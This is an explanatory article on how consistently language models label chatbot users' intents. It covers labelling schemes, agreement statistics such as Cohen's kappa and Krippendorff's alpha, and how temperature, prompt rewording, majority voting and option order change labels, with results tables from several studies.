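# How stable are the labels language models give to user goals and intents?

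## How language models label what users want

Intent labelling is the practice of sorting chatbot conversations by what the user wanted, using categories such as "write text" or "look up a fact". *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) reports millions of chatbot messages a day, more than any team of people could analyse. Companies and researchers therefore use a large language model, the same kind of program that runs the chatbot, to assign the categories. The model or person that assigns a category is called the labeller, and a labeller that rates another system's output is called a judge.

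To label what a user wants, a researcher gives a language model the conversation and a prompt (a text instruction) that lists and defines the allowed categories, then records the category the model returns. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) prints a prompt of this kind with three categories. "Asking" means seeking information or advice, "Doing" means requesting an output such as a redrafted email or a piece of code, and "Expressing" covers everything else. The scheme comes from *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a study by economists at Harvard and at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* reports the resulting shares as 49% Asking, 40% Doing and 11% Expressing. Automated tools did all of the sorting, and no researcher on the study read the users' messages.

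Once the labels are added up, people cite the totals on their own. Rijo (2026), in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, used newer OpenAI data to report a change in what people use ChatGPT for, with practical advice now the most common use at 28.1%. Southern (2026), in *6.9% Of ChatGPT Conversations Showed Purchase Intent In U.S. Panel*, reports how often users seem about to buy something, which matters to marketing teams deciding whether to advertise in ChatGPT. Research on programming tools uses similar labels. Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-chat*, label developers' prompts to coding agents as "debug", "understand", "refactor" and so on.

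Safety teams also count conversations, but in much rarer categories. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. The company adds that because these conversations are so rare, small differences in measurement can significantly change the reported number.

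### One conversation, three defensible labels

In an invented conversation, a user pastes in a Python script and asks why it is slow. The model explains, and the user then asks for an email telling a manager about the delay.

Suppose the labeller has to choose between "fix code", "learn a concept" and "write text". "Fix code" is plausible because people rarely paste in a slow script out of curiosity, and a faster script would remove the problem behind both messages. But the user asked *why*, got an explanation, and never requested changes to the code, which favours "learn a concept". "Write text" is also plausible, because the email is the only thing the user asked the model to produce. Two careful people could choose different labels without either making a mistake.

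An item's response set is all the labels that a labeller considers reasonable for it. The response set for the slow-script conversation plausibly has three labels. If the labeller is told to pick exactly one, which is known as a forced choice, the other two are not recorded.

Some of the difficulty depends on how much of a conversation each label covers. If the labeller takes one message at a time, the question about the script is Asking and the email request is Doing, with little room for dispute. The ChatGPT study took roughly this approach, labelling single messages with up to ten earlier ones as context. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, studied conversations donated by users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. To limit cost, they gave each whole conversation one topic, based on its first five exchanges.

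*AI in the Enterprise* (2026), a study of Microsoft's workplace assistant M365 Copilot, uses a third method. It picks one user prompt at random from each conversation and classifies it, with three others from the same conversation as context. The slow-script conversation has only two prompts, so the method is equally likely to pick the coding question or the writing request, and that choice alone can change the label.

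### Goal, intent and topic

"What the user wanted" is also ambiguous, because it can mean the topic, the intent or the goal. The topic is what the conversation is about, here Python performance and perhaps office correspondence. The intent is what the user is trying to get done with the model, here getting the slowness explained and an email drafted. The goal is the result the user wants outside the conversation, perhaps to deliver some figures or to stay on good terms with the manager. Goals are the hardest to label because users often don't state them. *Taxonomy of User Needs and Actions* (2025) argues that existing schemes fail to connect what users want to achieve with the conversational work they do to get there.

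Researchers use words such as "intent" and "purpose" inconsistently, so two papers can each publish a table of user intents and have measured different things. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026), which looks at conversations about finance and health, defines intent as the task a user is attempting, regardless of topic. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) defines it as the user's purpose for conversing, which sounds closer to a goal, but its nine categories include tasks such as summarisation and information lookup. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella use "purpose" only for whether a conversation serves work, coursework or personal life, and "intent" for Asking, Doing and Expressing.

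Labels for topic or output can also look like intent labels. Researchers at Rutgers University had a language model sort 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations into 28 subjects, and their report, *State of the Prompt*, says that about one in ten is mainly about health and medicine. That figure doesn't show whether people wanted a symptom explained or a letter to an insurer written. Anthropic (2026), the developer of the chatbot Claude, labels conversations by the main thing the model produced, and finds that explanations are the most common output at 17%. Under that scheme, the slow-script conversation could count as an explanation or an email draft, regardless of the user's reasons.

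### Closed and open labelling

Most of the schemes so far use closed labelling, in which the labeller chooses from a list of categories fixed in advance. The big advantage is that results from different studies can be compared. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella reused OpenAI's 24 topics so that they could compare their numbers with the company's.

How often labellers agree depends partly on where the boundaries between categories are drawn. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding User Experience in Large Language Model Interactions*, began with a list of intents that earlier researchers had drawn from Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot. After three annotators tried the list on 50 ChatGPT conversations, the team removed the "Learning" category and split its contents between information retrieval and problem solving. Their problem-solving category covers seeking answers, explanations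 or learning in technical fields, "especially coding". Under this list, the slow-script conversation counts as problem solving whether the user wants to fix code or learn a concept. Labellers would agree more often without knowing any more about the user, so an agreement figure obtained with seven broad categories is a poor guide to agreement with thirty narrow ones.

A model labeling from a closed list can be allowed to choose more than one label. *LLM Benchmark-User Need Misalignment for Climate Change* (2026) has the model give each item one to three intent labels, in ranked order. *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* (2026) records every function that applies to a conversation. In one of its datasets, content generation applies to 77.4% of conversations and information analysis to 35.0%, so the shares add up to more than 100%. These shares measure how often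 each function occurs and can't be compared directly with shares from studies that allow only one label per conversation.

In open labelling the model invents the categories as it goes through the data. Clio, Anthropic's system for studying conversations in bulk, does this in stages:

1. A model answers a question about each conversation, for example what task the user is asking for.
2. Software converts the answers into lists of numbers (embeddings) that place similar texts near each other, and a standard algorithm, k-means, groups the neighbours.
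3. A model looks at sample conversations from each group and writes a title and a summary.
4. The system arranges the groups into a hierarchy, from a few dozen broad patterns down to thousands of narrow ones.

*RAILS* (2026) works more incrementally. Its prompt contains a batch of user requests and the existing categories, along with the advice to prefer "the broader/more established category" when in doubt. Which categories are established depends on what the model has already processed.

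Open labelling can find uses that a preset list misses. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella let topics emerge separately for each country and found Urdu-English translation in Pakistan and religious questions in Nigeria and Pakistan, which the OpenAI list folds into generic categories. But each dataset then gets its own categories, and *Taxonomy of User Needs and Actions* calls such classifications brittle because researchers have to rebuild them for each new body of text. Microsoft's researchers combined open and closed labelling. They merged intents that a model had derived from public ChatGPT conversations with intents that product managers had proposed, then used the result as a closed list.

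### Stability and validity

A labeller's stability is how often it gives the same conversation the same label when nothing that should matter has changed, and its validity is whether the label is right. A labeller can easily be stable without being valid. For example, a program that answers "fix code" whenever a conversation contains code is perfectly stable, because it returns the same labels on every run, regardless of the order of the data. But it gives that label even when a student pastes in four lines of code from a textbook and asks what recursion means. A company that relied on this program would get a consistent estimate of how many people want code fixed, but the estimate would be too high.

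The dependence in the other direction is weaker. Suppose each conversation has exactly one right label, and two runs of a labeller differ on 10% of the conversations. At least one of the two labels for each of those conversations must be wrong, so the average error rate over the two runs is at least 5%. It could be far higher, since the runs may also agree on wrong labels. This minimum doesn't apply to conversations like the slow-script one, which can have more than one right label. A labeller that moves from "fix code" to "write text" may have made no error on either run, but the published counts still shift by one.

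A language model can label the same conversation differently when it is sent the same prompt again. The label can also change with the wording of the prompt, the number of labels allowed, and three kinds of order: the order in which the prompt lists the allowed labels (option order), the order in which the model writes several labels, ratings or reasons in one answer (output order), and the order in which the model receives the conversations (dataset order). The flip rate is the share of items whose label changes after an irrelevant change, such as reordering the options.

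### Measuring agreement

Percentage agreement, the complement of the flip rate, is the share of items that get matching labels from two labellers. The labellers can be two people, a model and a person, or one model on two runs. Comparing two runs of a model measures its stability, while comparing the model with a person gives evidence about its validity, to the extent that the person's labels can be trusted.

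Percentage agreement is easy to read and can flatter a labeller badly, because some matches would happen by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed proportion of agreement, and $p_e$ is the proportion expected by chance. $p_e$ is the sum, over all categories, of the share of items one labeller put in the category multiplied by the share the other put there.

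Suppose labellers A and B sort 100 conversations into "fix code" and "write text". Each uses "fix code" 70 times and "write text" 30 times, and they agree on 80 conversations.

| | B: fix code | B: write text | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: fix code | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| A: write text | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

Chance agreement is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.22 / 0.42, or about 0.52. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* explains this ratio as the labellers' agreement beyond chance divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. A and B exceeded chance agreement by 22 percentage points out of a possible 42.

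Correcting for chance agreement matters most for rare categories. If A and B each flag 10 of 100 conversations for signs of self-harm but never flag the same one, they still agree on 80 conversations, all of them unflagged. Chance alone would lead them to agree on about 82, so kappa is slightly negative, at about −0.11.

The definition of "chance" is a modelling choice, however. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* gives several definitions, and the simplest assumes that each labeller tosses a fair coin. That makes $p_e$ equal to 0.5 and raises the coefficient for the table above from 0.52 to 0.60 for the same labels.

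Kappa in this form takes two labellers, and both must label every item. Krippendorff's alpha works for any number of labellers and allows missing labels. It starts from disagreement:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

With plain categories and two labels for every conversation, $D_o$ is the share of conversations on which the labels differ. $D_e$ is the chance that two labels drawn at random from the pool of all labels differ. In the example, $D_o$ is 0.20. The pool holds 140 "fix code" and 60 "write text" labels, so $D_e$ is about 0.42 and alpha is about 0.53, nearly the same as kappa. The calculation excludes conversations with only one label, because there is no second label to compare.

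Standards differ on whether 0.52 or 0.53 is good enough. A widely used scale by Landis and Koch classifies kappas from 0.41 to 0.60 as moderate, although they offered no evidence for the cut-offs. Social scientists who work with alpha commonly want at least 0.80, accept values down to 0.667 for tentative conclusions, and discard data below that, which would include A and B's labels.

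## Repeated runs and reworded prompts

The simplest test of stability is to send a model the same conversation with the same prompt twice. If the two labels differ, the cause must lie in the model or the computers that run it, not in the user or the categories.

### Sampling and temperature

A language model writes its answer in tokens, which are short pieces of text. At each step it computes a score for every possible next token, converts the scores into probabilities, and draws one token at random according to those probabilities. Suppose the label for the slow-script conversation has a 0.7 probability of being "fix code" and a 0.3 probability of being "write text". Over many runs, about 70% of the labels will be "fix code", but any two runs will agree only 58% of the time, because 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58.

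The temperature is a setting that makes the draw more or less random. If $z_i$ is the score of option $i$ and $T$ is the temperature, the probability of option $i$ is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Dividing the scores by a small $T$ widens the gaps between them, so the leading option gains probability. If "fix code" has a probability of 0.7 at temperature 1, it has 0.84 at temperature 0.5 and 0.60 at temperature 2. A label that starts at 0.99 stays above 0.9 over the same range. Moderate temperatures therefore mostly change the labels of borderline items. In *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026), researchers had a model classify each passage of UK police logs five times at temperature 0.7, so that mixed labels would identify the passages near a decision boundary.

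Many labellers write out their reasoning before the label, and the software samples every token of that reasoning too. One run might begin with the email to the manager and another with the Python code. The reasoning may then make one label nearly certain in the first run and a different label nearly certain in the second. A high probability on the final token is therefore weak evidence that a rerun would give the same label.

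### Why temperature 0 is not enough

At temperature 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the software takes the token with the highest score instead. This removes the random draw, but the scores can still vary slightly. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the result. In ordinary double-precision arithmetic, for example, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) differ in the last digit.

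A shared server processes many customers' requests together in batches, and the batch size depends on traffic. A different batch size can change the order in which the chip adds numbers, which slightly changes the results. If two tokens are almost tied, that small difference can change which one ranks higher, and everything the model writes afterwards follows from the new token. Providers also sometimes update a model without announcing it. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) lists this as a cause of varying output, alongside sampling and rounding.

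Rerunning a prompt at temperature 0 usually changes few labels. In *AIn't Nothing But a Survey?* (2025), three models coded German survey answers twice at temperature 0 with a fixed seed (a number meant to make random draws repeatable). Only Mistral NeMo returned identical codes. GPT-4o and Llama 3.2 came close, with intraclass correlations above 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026), a study of security flaws in add-ons for AI agents, reports that 11 of 200 labels changed on a rerun at temperature 0.

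Some stability figures hide changes in individual labels. In *LLM-Based Website Classification for Targeted Web Measurements* (2025), five runs at temperature 0 produced accuracy scores with a standard deviation of at most 0.008. But accuracy stays the same if one website's label becomes right and another's becomes wrong. Testing whether individual labels are repeatable requires comparing them item by item across runs.

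*Benchmarking Large Language Models for Linguistic Annotation* (Tichý, Marklová and colleagues, 2026) tested three models repeatedly at six temperatures from 0 to 2. The models sorted 115 uses of the word "like" in British conversation by their function. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave the same labels on every run at temperatures 0 and 0.5, and its kappa between runs was still 0.88 at temperature 2. DeepSeek-V4 Pro, in a mode that writes long reasoning, had a kappa of only about 0.77 to 0.80 at temperatures from 0 to 1, so lowering the temperature made it almost no more consistent. This may be because long reasoning gives a close decision many chances to go the other way. At temperature 1.5 both DeepSeek runs failed completely, largely because the model no longer produced answers in the required format.

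### Which tasks give repeatable labels

Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024), in *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, had GPT-4 repeatedly rate summaries of news articles for qualities such as coherence and relevance. GPT-4's repeated ratings agreed with each other less than human experts' ratings did (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.587 versus 0.659). The paper's main text doesn't give the temperature for those reruns, and a lower one would probably have raised GPT-4's figure. The model dates from June 2023, so the result is now mostly of historical interest.

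Newer measurements range from near-perfect to moderate agreement, and much of the variation seems to come from the task. Shrestha (2026), in *When Do LLMs Actually Help With Data Quality?*, asked GPT-4o-mini whether two shop listings described the same product. Five runs at temperature 0.7 gave identical answers for 99% of 200 pairs. GPT-4o-mini is an old, small model and the temperature was not especially low, but the question was easy. Across the full dataset, a simple rule that counted shared words in the product names did about as well as the model. When the text nearly determines the answer, the probabilities are close to 0 or 1, so sampling rarely changes the label.

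In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, Shvets (2026) used a much more interpretive task. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini Pro and Qwen 3.8 Max each divided three Sumerian myths into segments and gave every segment one of seven functions, such as "disruption" or "negotiation". Each model did this ten times, each time in a fresh chat. Kappa between runs of the same model ranged from 0.50 to 0.85, depending on the model and the myth. Their labels were much less repeatable than GPT-4o-mini's, even though these models were far more capable.

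Part of that gap comes from the set-up. The models received the names of the seven functions without definitions, so their interpretation of "exchange", for example, could change from run to run. They also set the segment boundaries, and moving a boundary changes the label of every line it passes over. Shvets used the models' chat websites at default settings, which may have lowered agreement further. According to *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026), GPT 5.4's test–retest reliability on a common-sense benchmark was 95.9% through the programming interface and 77.5% through the chat interface. Claude Haiku's reliability differed little between the two.

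A human expert who had invented the labelling scheme applied it to the same myths three times, with kappas of only 0.17 to 0.29. The human runs were between five weeks and ten months apart, while each model's runs were nearly simultaneous. The expert may have changed their mind about a myth between runs, so the comparison doesn't show that models label more consistently than people.

The number of categories matters as well. In *A Thousand Faces* (2026), models played people responding to persuasive messages, and the researchers compared repeated replies in two ways. When they asked only whether the simulated person had accepted, 90% to 97% of pairs matched. When they used all seven possible states, 57% to 75% matched. The replies were the same in both counts, so the finer categories alone account for the drop. (This is variation in what the models wrote as well as in how they would label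 it, so the figures are not estimates for a labeller.)

On a given task, agreement between runs still varies with the model and temperature. *Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions* (2025) tested a subjective task, spotting unhelpful patterns of thinking in text. Over five runs, Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two labellers) was 0.78 for GPT-4 at temperature 0.5 and between 0.52 and 0.54 for the newer GPT-4o at 0.7.

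Averages can also hide a few very unstable items. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two judges compared pairs of answers at temperature 1.0 and changed about 14% of their verdicts on a rerun. Each judge had a flip rate above 20% on eight of the 29 questions, and GPT-4.1-mini was no more consistent than chance on one reasoning question, with a flip rate of 56%.

### Reruns of intent labels

Labels for chatbot intents are likely to vary between runs because the categories overlap, users leave their goals unstated, and several labels may fit. Published figures on how much they vary are scarce. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* used GPT-4o-mini at temperature 0 to label user intent, with reasoning before each label. This is a sensible way to reduce variation, but the evidence on temperature 0 suggests that some will remain.

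Research on a related task, labelling why one academic paper cites another, suggests that intent labels may change between runs of the same prompt. *A Large-Scale Dataset and Citation Intent Classification in Turkish with LLMs* (2025) reports that the same sentence, with the same prompt, was labelled "Basis" in one run and "Discuss" in the next.

The closest measurement with usable numbers concerns reports that software users file when something seems broken. In *An Empirical Study on Improving LLM-Based Issue Classification through Domain-Informed Analysis*, Gupta, Wright and Rodríguez-Pérez (2026) sorted 428 of these reports into three classes: a bug in the project's own code, a bug caused by something outside it, or not a bug. They ran six models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek R1, three times with each of three prompts at temperature 0.2. All three runs gave the same label to 81.5%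 to 97.2% of reports, depending on the model and prompt, averaging 89.5%.

Bugs with an outside cause were the least stable class, at 80.1%, against 94.1% for bugs in the project's own code. These reports often contain conflicting evidence, since a failure can be real even though the project's developers didn't cause it. If intent labels behave similarly, about one conversation in ten would get different labels across three runs, and the share would be higher among conversations that fall between two categories. In *AI Persona, Service Consumption, and User Intent Entropy* (2026), human reviewers disagreed with a model's intent labels mostly when opening messages were brief, ambiguous or had several intents, which suggests that these are the conversations that fall between categories.

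### Reworded instructions

Rerunning the same prompt can't show how much the labels depend on the researcher's wording. A paraphrase changes the model's input and with it the scores of all the labels. If "Classify the user's intent" makes "fix code" the top-scoring label and "What does this user want?" makes it "write text", each prompt could repeat its own label on every run at temperature 0, and only comparing the two prompts would reveal the disagreement.

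Rewording usually changes more labels than rerunning does. In *Agent Skills in the Wild*, 18 of 200 labels changed with a new prompt, compared with 11 on a plain rerun. Seven items changed both times. Only about one would have done so if the two kinds of change were unrelated, so the same borderline cases seem to be vulnerable to both.

Barrie, Palaiologou and Törnberg (2025), in *Prompt Stability Scoring for Text Annotation with Large Language Models*, turned the two tests into a standard procedure, the Prompt Stability Score:

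1. The researcher writes a prompt and draws a sample of texts, up to 500 in the paper's own tests.
2. The model labels the whole sample 30 times with that prompt. The software treats each run as a separate labeller and computes Krippendorff's alpha, which gives the score within one prompt.
3. A paraphrasing program called PEGASUS rewrites the prompt. It has a temperature of its own, separate from the labeller's, and higher values produce wording further from the original. The paper used 25 values from 0.1 to 5.0, with ten paraphrases at each. The instruction about the format of the answer stayed the same.
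4. The model labels the sample three times with each paraphrase, and the software computes a score between prompts for each paraphrasing temperature.
5. The software repeats the calculation on random resamples of the data to put a margin of error around each score.

The researcher then looks at where the score drops. High paraphrasing temperatures garble some prompts, so unstable labels are expected there. But if the score drops among paraphrases that still make sense, another team describing the same categories in its own words might get different results. Barrie and colleagues suggest investigating any score below 0.8.

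The tests covered six political and news datasets and mainly used GPT-3.5 at temperature 0.1. Most stability scores for repeated runs of one prompt were above 0.8, but some scores across reworded prompts fell quickly even when the paraphrases were close to the original. One of the least stable tasks was guessing how an American had voted from a profile that didn't mention party or ideology. A newer OpenAI model gave more stable labels on other difficult tasks but hardly improved on this one, presumably because the profile didn't contain enough information.

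Some of the instability came from formatting. When the prompt asked for a numerical code, the model sometimes returned a sentence such as "This text is about the environment", which the software counted as a different label. The same can happen with intent labels, so the raw answers are worth checking before blaming the categories. The tests are also fairly cheap to run. The full set cost about $158, and samples of 2%, costing about $3, showed the same basic trends for most datasets.

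Liu (2026), in *What Is Actually Being Annotated?*, applied a similar idea, inter-prompt reliability, to a task close to intent labelling. GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 8B labelled questions by the kind of answer they called for, such as a person, a place or a number. Liu wrote 20 prompts with the same meaning, half formal and half conversational, and ran them at temperature 0 on 500 questions. GPT-4o mini's accuracy ranged from 54.6% to 80.8% depending on the prompt, and two prompts gave the same label about 71% of the time on average. A study that used only one of these prompts would not have detected this variation.

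Liu also concludes that wording matters less when a task depends on factual knowledge, based on a second experiment in which the models rated political claims on a six-step scale of truthfulness. This conclusion is weaker than it looks, because agreement between prompts was high only when near misses on the scale earned partial credit. When Liu counted only exact matches, pairs of prompts agreed on between 46% and 71% of claims, which is no better than on the question task. The level of agreement did vary less from one pair of prompts to another, but that doesn't mean an individual label will stay the same when the prompt is reworded.

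The effect of rewording also depends on which words change. Li, Papay and Klinger (2025), in *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?*, collected 100 answers per text and prompt from each of five open models, then measured how far each rewording shifted the distribution of answers (0 means no shift). In an emotion-labelling task, replacing the verb in the instruction shifted the distribution by 0.02 to 0.13, while replacing the names of the emotions with synonyms shifted it by 0.25 to 0.44. Human annotators also changed their answers when the emotions were renamed, but changing a conjunction in the instruction had no significant effect on their answers.

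So renaming a category can change how both people and models apply it, because a labeller reads the name as well as the definition. Two studies that use different names for one intent, such as "doing" and "requesting an output", are to some extent measuring different things, even if they define it the same way.

The choice of model can matter more than the framing of the prompt. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026), researchers told models to label as various kinds of expert. Kappa was about 0.68 to 0.90 between two personas on the same model, and about 0.48 to 0.64 between two models with the same persona. Similarly, in *Agentic Analysis for Agentic Infrastructure* (2026), two of the models tested gave almost identical labels across three rounds, but agreement across four models on the type of argument in a text was only about 0.53 to 0.55.

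### Majority voting

The usual remedy is to run the labeller several times and keep the most common label. Take the conversation where "fix code" has a probability of 0.7 and "write text" 0.3. With five runs, "fix code" wins if it comes up at least three times, which has a probability of

$$10(0.7^3)(0.3^2) + 5(0.7^4)(0.3) + 0.7^5 \approx 0.837$$

If a researcher takes a second vote of five, the two winners match with probability 0.837² + 0.163², or about 73%. Two single runs would match 58% of the time. The benefit depends heavily on how lopsided the probabilities were to begin with:

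| Probability of the favoured label | Two single runs agree | Two majorities of five agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.55 | 50.5% | 52% |
| 0.70 | 58% | 73% |
| 0.90 | 82% | 98% |

When two labels each have a probability of 0.5, voting does nothing because neither label has an advantage. Voting therefore helps least with the conversations whose labels are least stable. It works well when one label is clearly favoured, but may not be worth the money. Shrestha's five-run vote raised F1, a score that accounts for both missed and false matches, from 0.969 to 0.974 at five times the cost.

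Numerical ratings from repeated runs can be averaged instead of put to a vote. *Can We Trust AI-Inferred User States* (2026), which tested models on user states such as engagement, found that these averages were substantially more reliable than single ratings for every model. Stureborg and colleagues had a model reason before rating a summary and found that averaging several samples at a moderate temperature improved agreement with experts, but a single rating at temperature 0 without reasoning agreed with them even more closely.

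The arithmetic also assumes that the probabilities stay fixed between votes. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) compares pairs of 50-run votes by GPT-4.1-mini on difficult science questions. Even where the first vote was nearly unanimous, the second had a different winner 17% of the time. Chance alone would be very unlikely to produce that result if the probabilities were the same in both votes. The two votes were sampled under different conditions, so something in the set-up had probably changed the probabilities. Repeating a prompt under one configuration can't average out a change caused by a later configuration.

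Repeated runs of one prompt cannot average out the effect of its wording. Averaging that out requires votes from different prompts. Liu found that agreement rose from about 71% between single prompts to about 95% between votes of ten prompts. Some of the rise may be an artefact, since two random groups of ten drawn from the same 20 prompts share five on average.

Voting can't correct a stable error, and it can make an error more frequent. If "fix code" is the wrong label in the example above, a single run is wrong 70% of the time and a majority vote of five runs is wrong 84% of the time. Gupta and colleagues' results suggest that stable errors are common in hard categories. After voting, about 51% of the labels for bugs with an outside cause were wrong, but the three runs had disagreed on only about 20% of those reports. So at least three in ten of the reports must have received the same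 wrong label in all three runs.

Different prompts can also agree on a wrong answer, which Liu calls "stubborn consistency". In *When LLMs Annotate*, Panahi, Kelleher and Nedumpozhimana (2026) used eight prompts at temperature 0 to have six models judge whether one Farsi sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Every model gave some items the same wrong label under all eight prompts. Among items whose label stayed the same across prompts, the share that were wrong was larger for open models such as Aya-23 than for Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4o. Many of the items whose label changed turned out to have an ambiguous or mistaken reference label, so when prompts disagree, rereading the item can be more useful than choosing its label by vote.

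## The order in which the label options are listed

A prompt for closed labelling has to list the categories in some order. For user intents, no order is more correct than another, so moving "fix code" from the top of the list to the bottom shouldn't change any labels. Rerunning the same prompt can't show whether order affects the labels, because the order is the same in every run.

### The flip rate and its baseline

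The test keeps the conversations and the set of labels fixed and rearranges only the list. If $y_i(\pi)$ is the label that conversation $i$ gets when the options appear in order $\pi$, the flip rate over $N$ conversations is

$$F = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[y_i(\pi_1) \neq y_i(\pi_2)\right]$$

The bracketed term is 1 if the two labels differ and 0 if they match. The comparison has to use the categories, not their letters, because a labeller that answers "A" both times has changed its label if "A" stood for "fix code" in the first list and "write text" in the second.

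Some researchers try more than two orders. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) rotates the list until every option has appeared once in every position, and counts a question as flipped if any rotation changes the answer. Extra orders can raise this count but not lower it, so a flip rate from five orders isn't comparable with one from two.

Some labels would change on a rerun even with the options in the same order, so the flip rate after reordering should be compared with the flip rate after a plain rerun. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) reports both rates for a model that compares pairs of items from political science studies. Repeating an identical request changed the winner 1.4% of the time. Swapping the two items changed it 8.8% of the time in one study and 8.5% in another, so order accounts for most of those flips.

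The gap between the two rates is harder to interpret when the labeller samples at a high temperature. Suppose that at temperature 1 the labeller gives the slow-script conversation the label "fix code" with probability 0.7 under one order and 0.4 under another, and otherwise chooses "write text". At temperature 0, switching between these orders always changes the label. At temperature 1, two runs with different orders disagree 54% of the time, but two runs with the same order disagree 42% or 48% of the time, depending on the order. Changing the order therefore raises the flip rate by only about nine percentage points on average, even though it shifts the probability of "fix code" by 30.

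### The 2023 test on intent labels

In *Primacy Effect of ChatGPT*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2023) ran an early version of this test on real intent categories. They listed all of a dataset's labels in the prompt in random order, had gpt-3.5-turbo answer at temperature 0, then shuffled the list and asked again.

| Dataset | What the label describes | Labels | Changed after a shuffle |
|---|---|---|---|
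| MASSIVE | Intent of a short request | 60 | 32.8% |
| 20 Newsgroups | Topic of an online post | 20 | 34.1% |
| Banking77 | Intent of a bank customer's question | 77 | 35.7% |
| GoEmotions | Emotion in a Reddit comment | 28 | 69.3% |
| TACRED | Relation between two things named in a sentence | 42 | 87.9% |

The changed answers tended to be labels near the top of the list, which the paper calls a primacy effect. It attributes the differences between datasets to difficulty. Earlier work had found that language models struggle to extract relations from text, and the order has more influence when the text gives a model little basis for telling the labels apart. The length of the list doesn't explain these differences, since Banking77 has the most labels and one of the lowest rates of changed answers.

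Later experiments support the difficulty account more directly. Across 41 open models and 12 benchmarks, Ok and colleagues found that flip rates fell as accuracy rose, with a rank correlation of −0.95. Within a benchmark, flips were concentrated on questions where the two leading options had similar probabilities. The link between accuracy and flip rate is partly arithmetic. Two different answers can't both be right, so if a labeller is right 97% of the time under each of two orders, at most 6% of its labels can flip. This may be why Tamba, in a test summarised in *Bits or permutations?* (2026), found statistically detectable order effects in four commercial models only where accuracy was roughly 60% to 95%.

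Wang, Cai and colleagues also trained BERT, an older and much smaller language model, to sort the same texts. None of its labels changed, because a BERT classifier has one fixed output per category and is not given a list of options to reorder. However, someone has to supply labelled training examples and retrain the classifier whenever the categories change.

The 35.7% figure describes a model from 2023 and has no baseline for how often labels change when the same request is rerun. *Consider, Then Choose* (Huang, Teng and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 300 questions covering 20 of the Banking77 intents. Shuffling the options once changed 17.0% of the labels from Qwen3-8B, a small open model, 7.7% from Gemma 4 12B and 5.9% from OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna. GPT-6 Luna gave identical answers to repeated requests, so the order caused its label changes. These models answered in one step without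 written reasoning, and choosing among 20 intents is easier than choosing among 77, so the results don't show exactly how much models have improved since 2023.

### Ten models on an ordered scale

The broadest recent test is Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?* Ordinal classification means assigning an item to a step on a ranked scale. Ten models rated 200 sentences from film reviews on five steps, from "very negative" to "very positive". Each prompt also contained 25 demonstrations, which are worked examples with the right label attached. The researchers measured the prediction flip rate (PFR), their name for the flip rate, with three probes:

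1. **Option order.** The list runs from "1: very negative" to "5: very positive", then from "1: very positive" to "5: very negative". The numbers on the worked examples change to match.
2. **Demonstration order.** The same 25 examples appear in their original order, grouped by class from lowest to highest, grouped from highest to lowest, or in a random order.
3. **Demonstration placement.** The examples come before the sentence to be rated, after it, or half on each side.

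The first three columns of results below are from temperature 0. The last two are from temperature 0.7 and compare a plain rerun with one that reverses the option list.

| Model | Option order | Example order | Example placement | Plain rerun (0.7) | Option order (0.7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 8.5% | 18.0% | 32.5% | 5.0% | 10.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 9.5% | 29.0% | 19.0% | 7.5% | 9.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.5% | 18.0% | 61.5% | 0.0% | 10.5% |
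| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14.0% | 10.0% | 13.5% | 4.5% | 13.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 16.5% | 30.0% | 27.5% | 13.0% | 14.5% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 17.0% | 12.0% | 17.5% | 13.5% | 15.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.0% | 24.0% | 22.5% | 5.0% | 16.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 18.0% | 30.5% | 34.0% | 16.0% | 21.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 19.5% | 24.5% | 20.0% | 6.0% | 18.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 19.5% | 33.0% | 39.4% | 6.0% | 18.5% |

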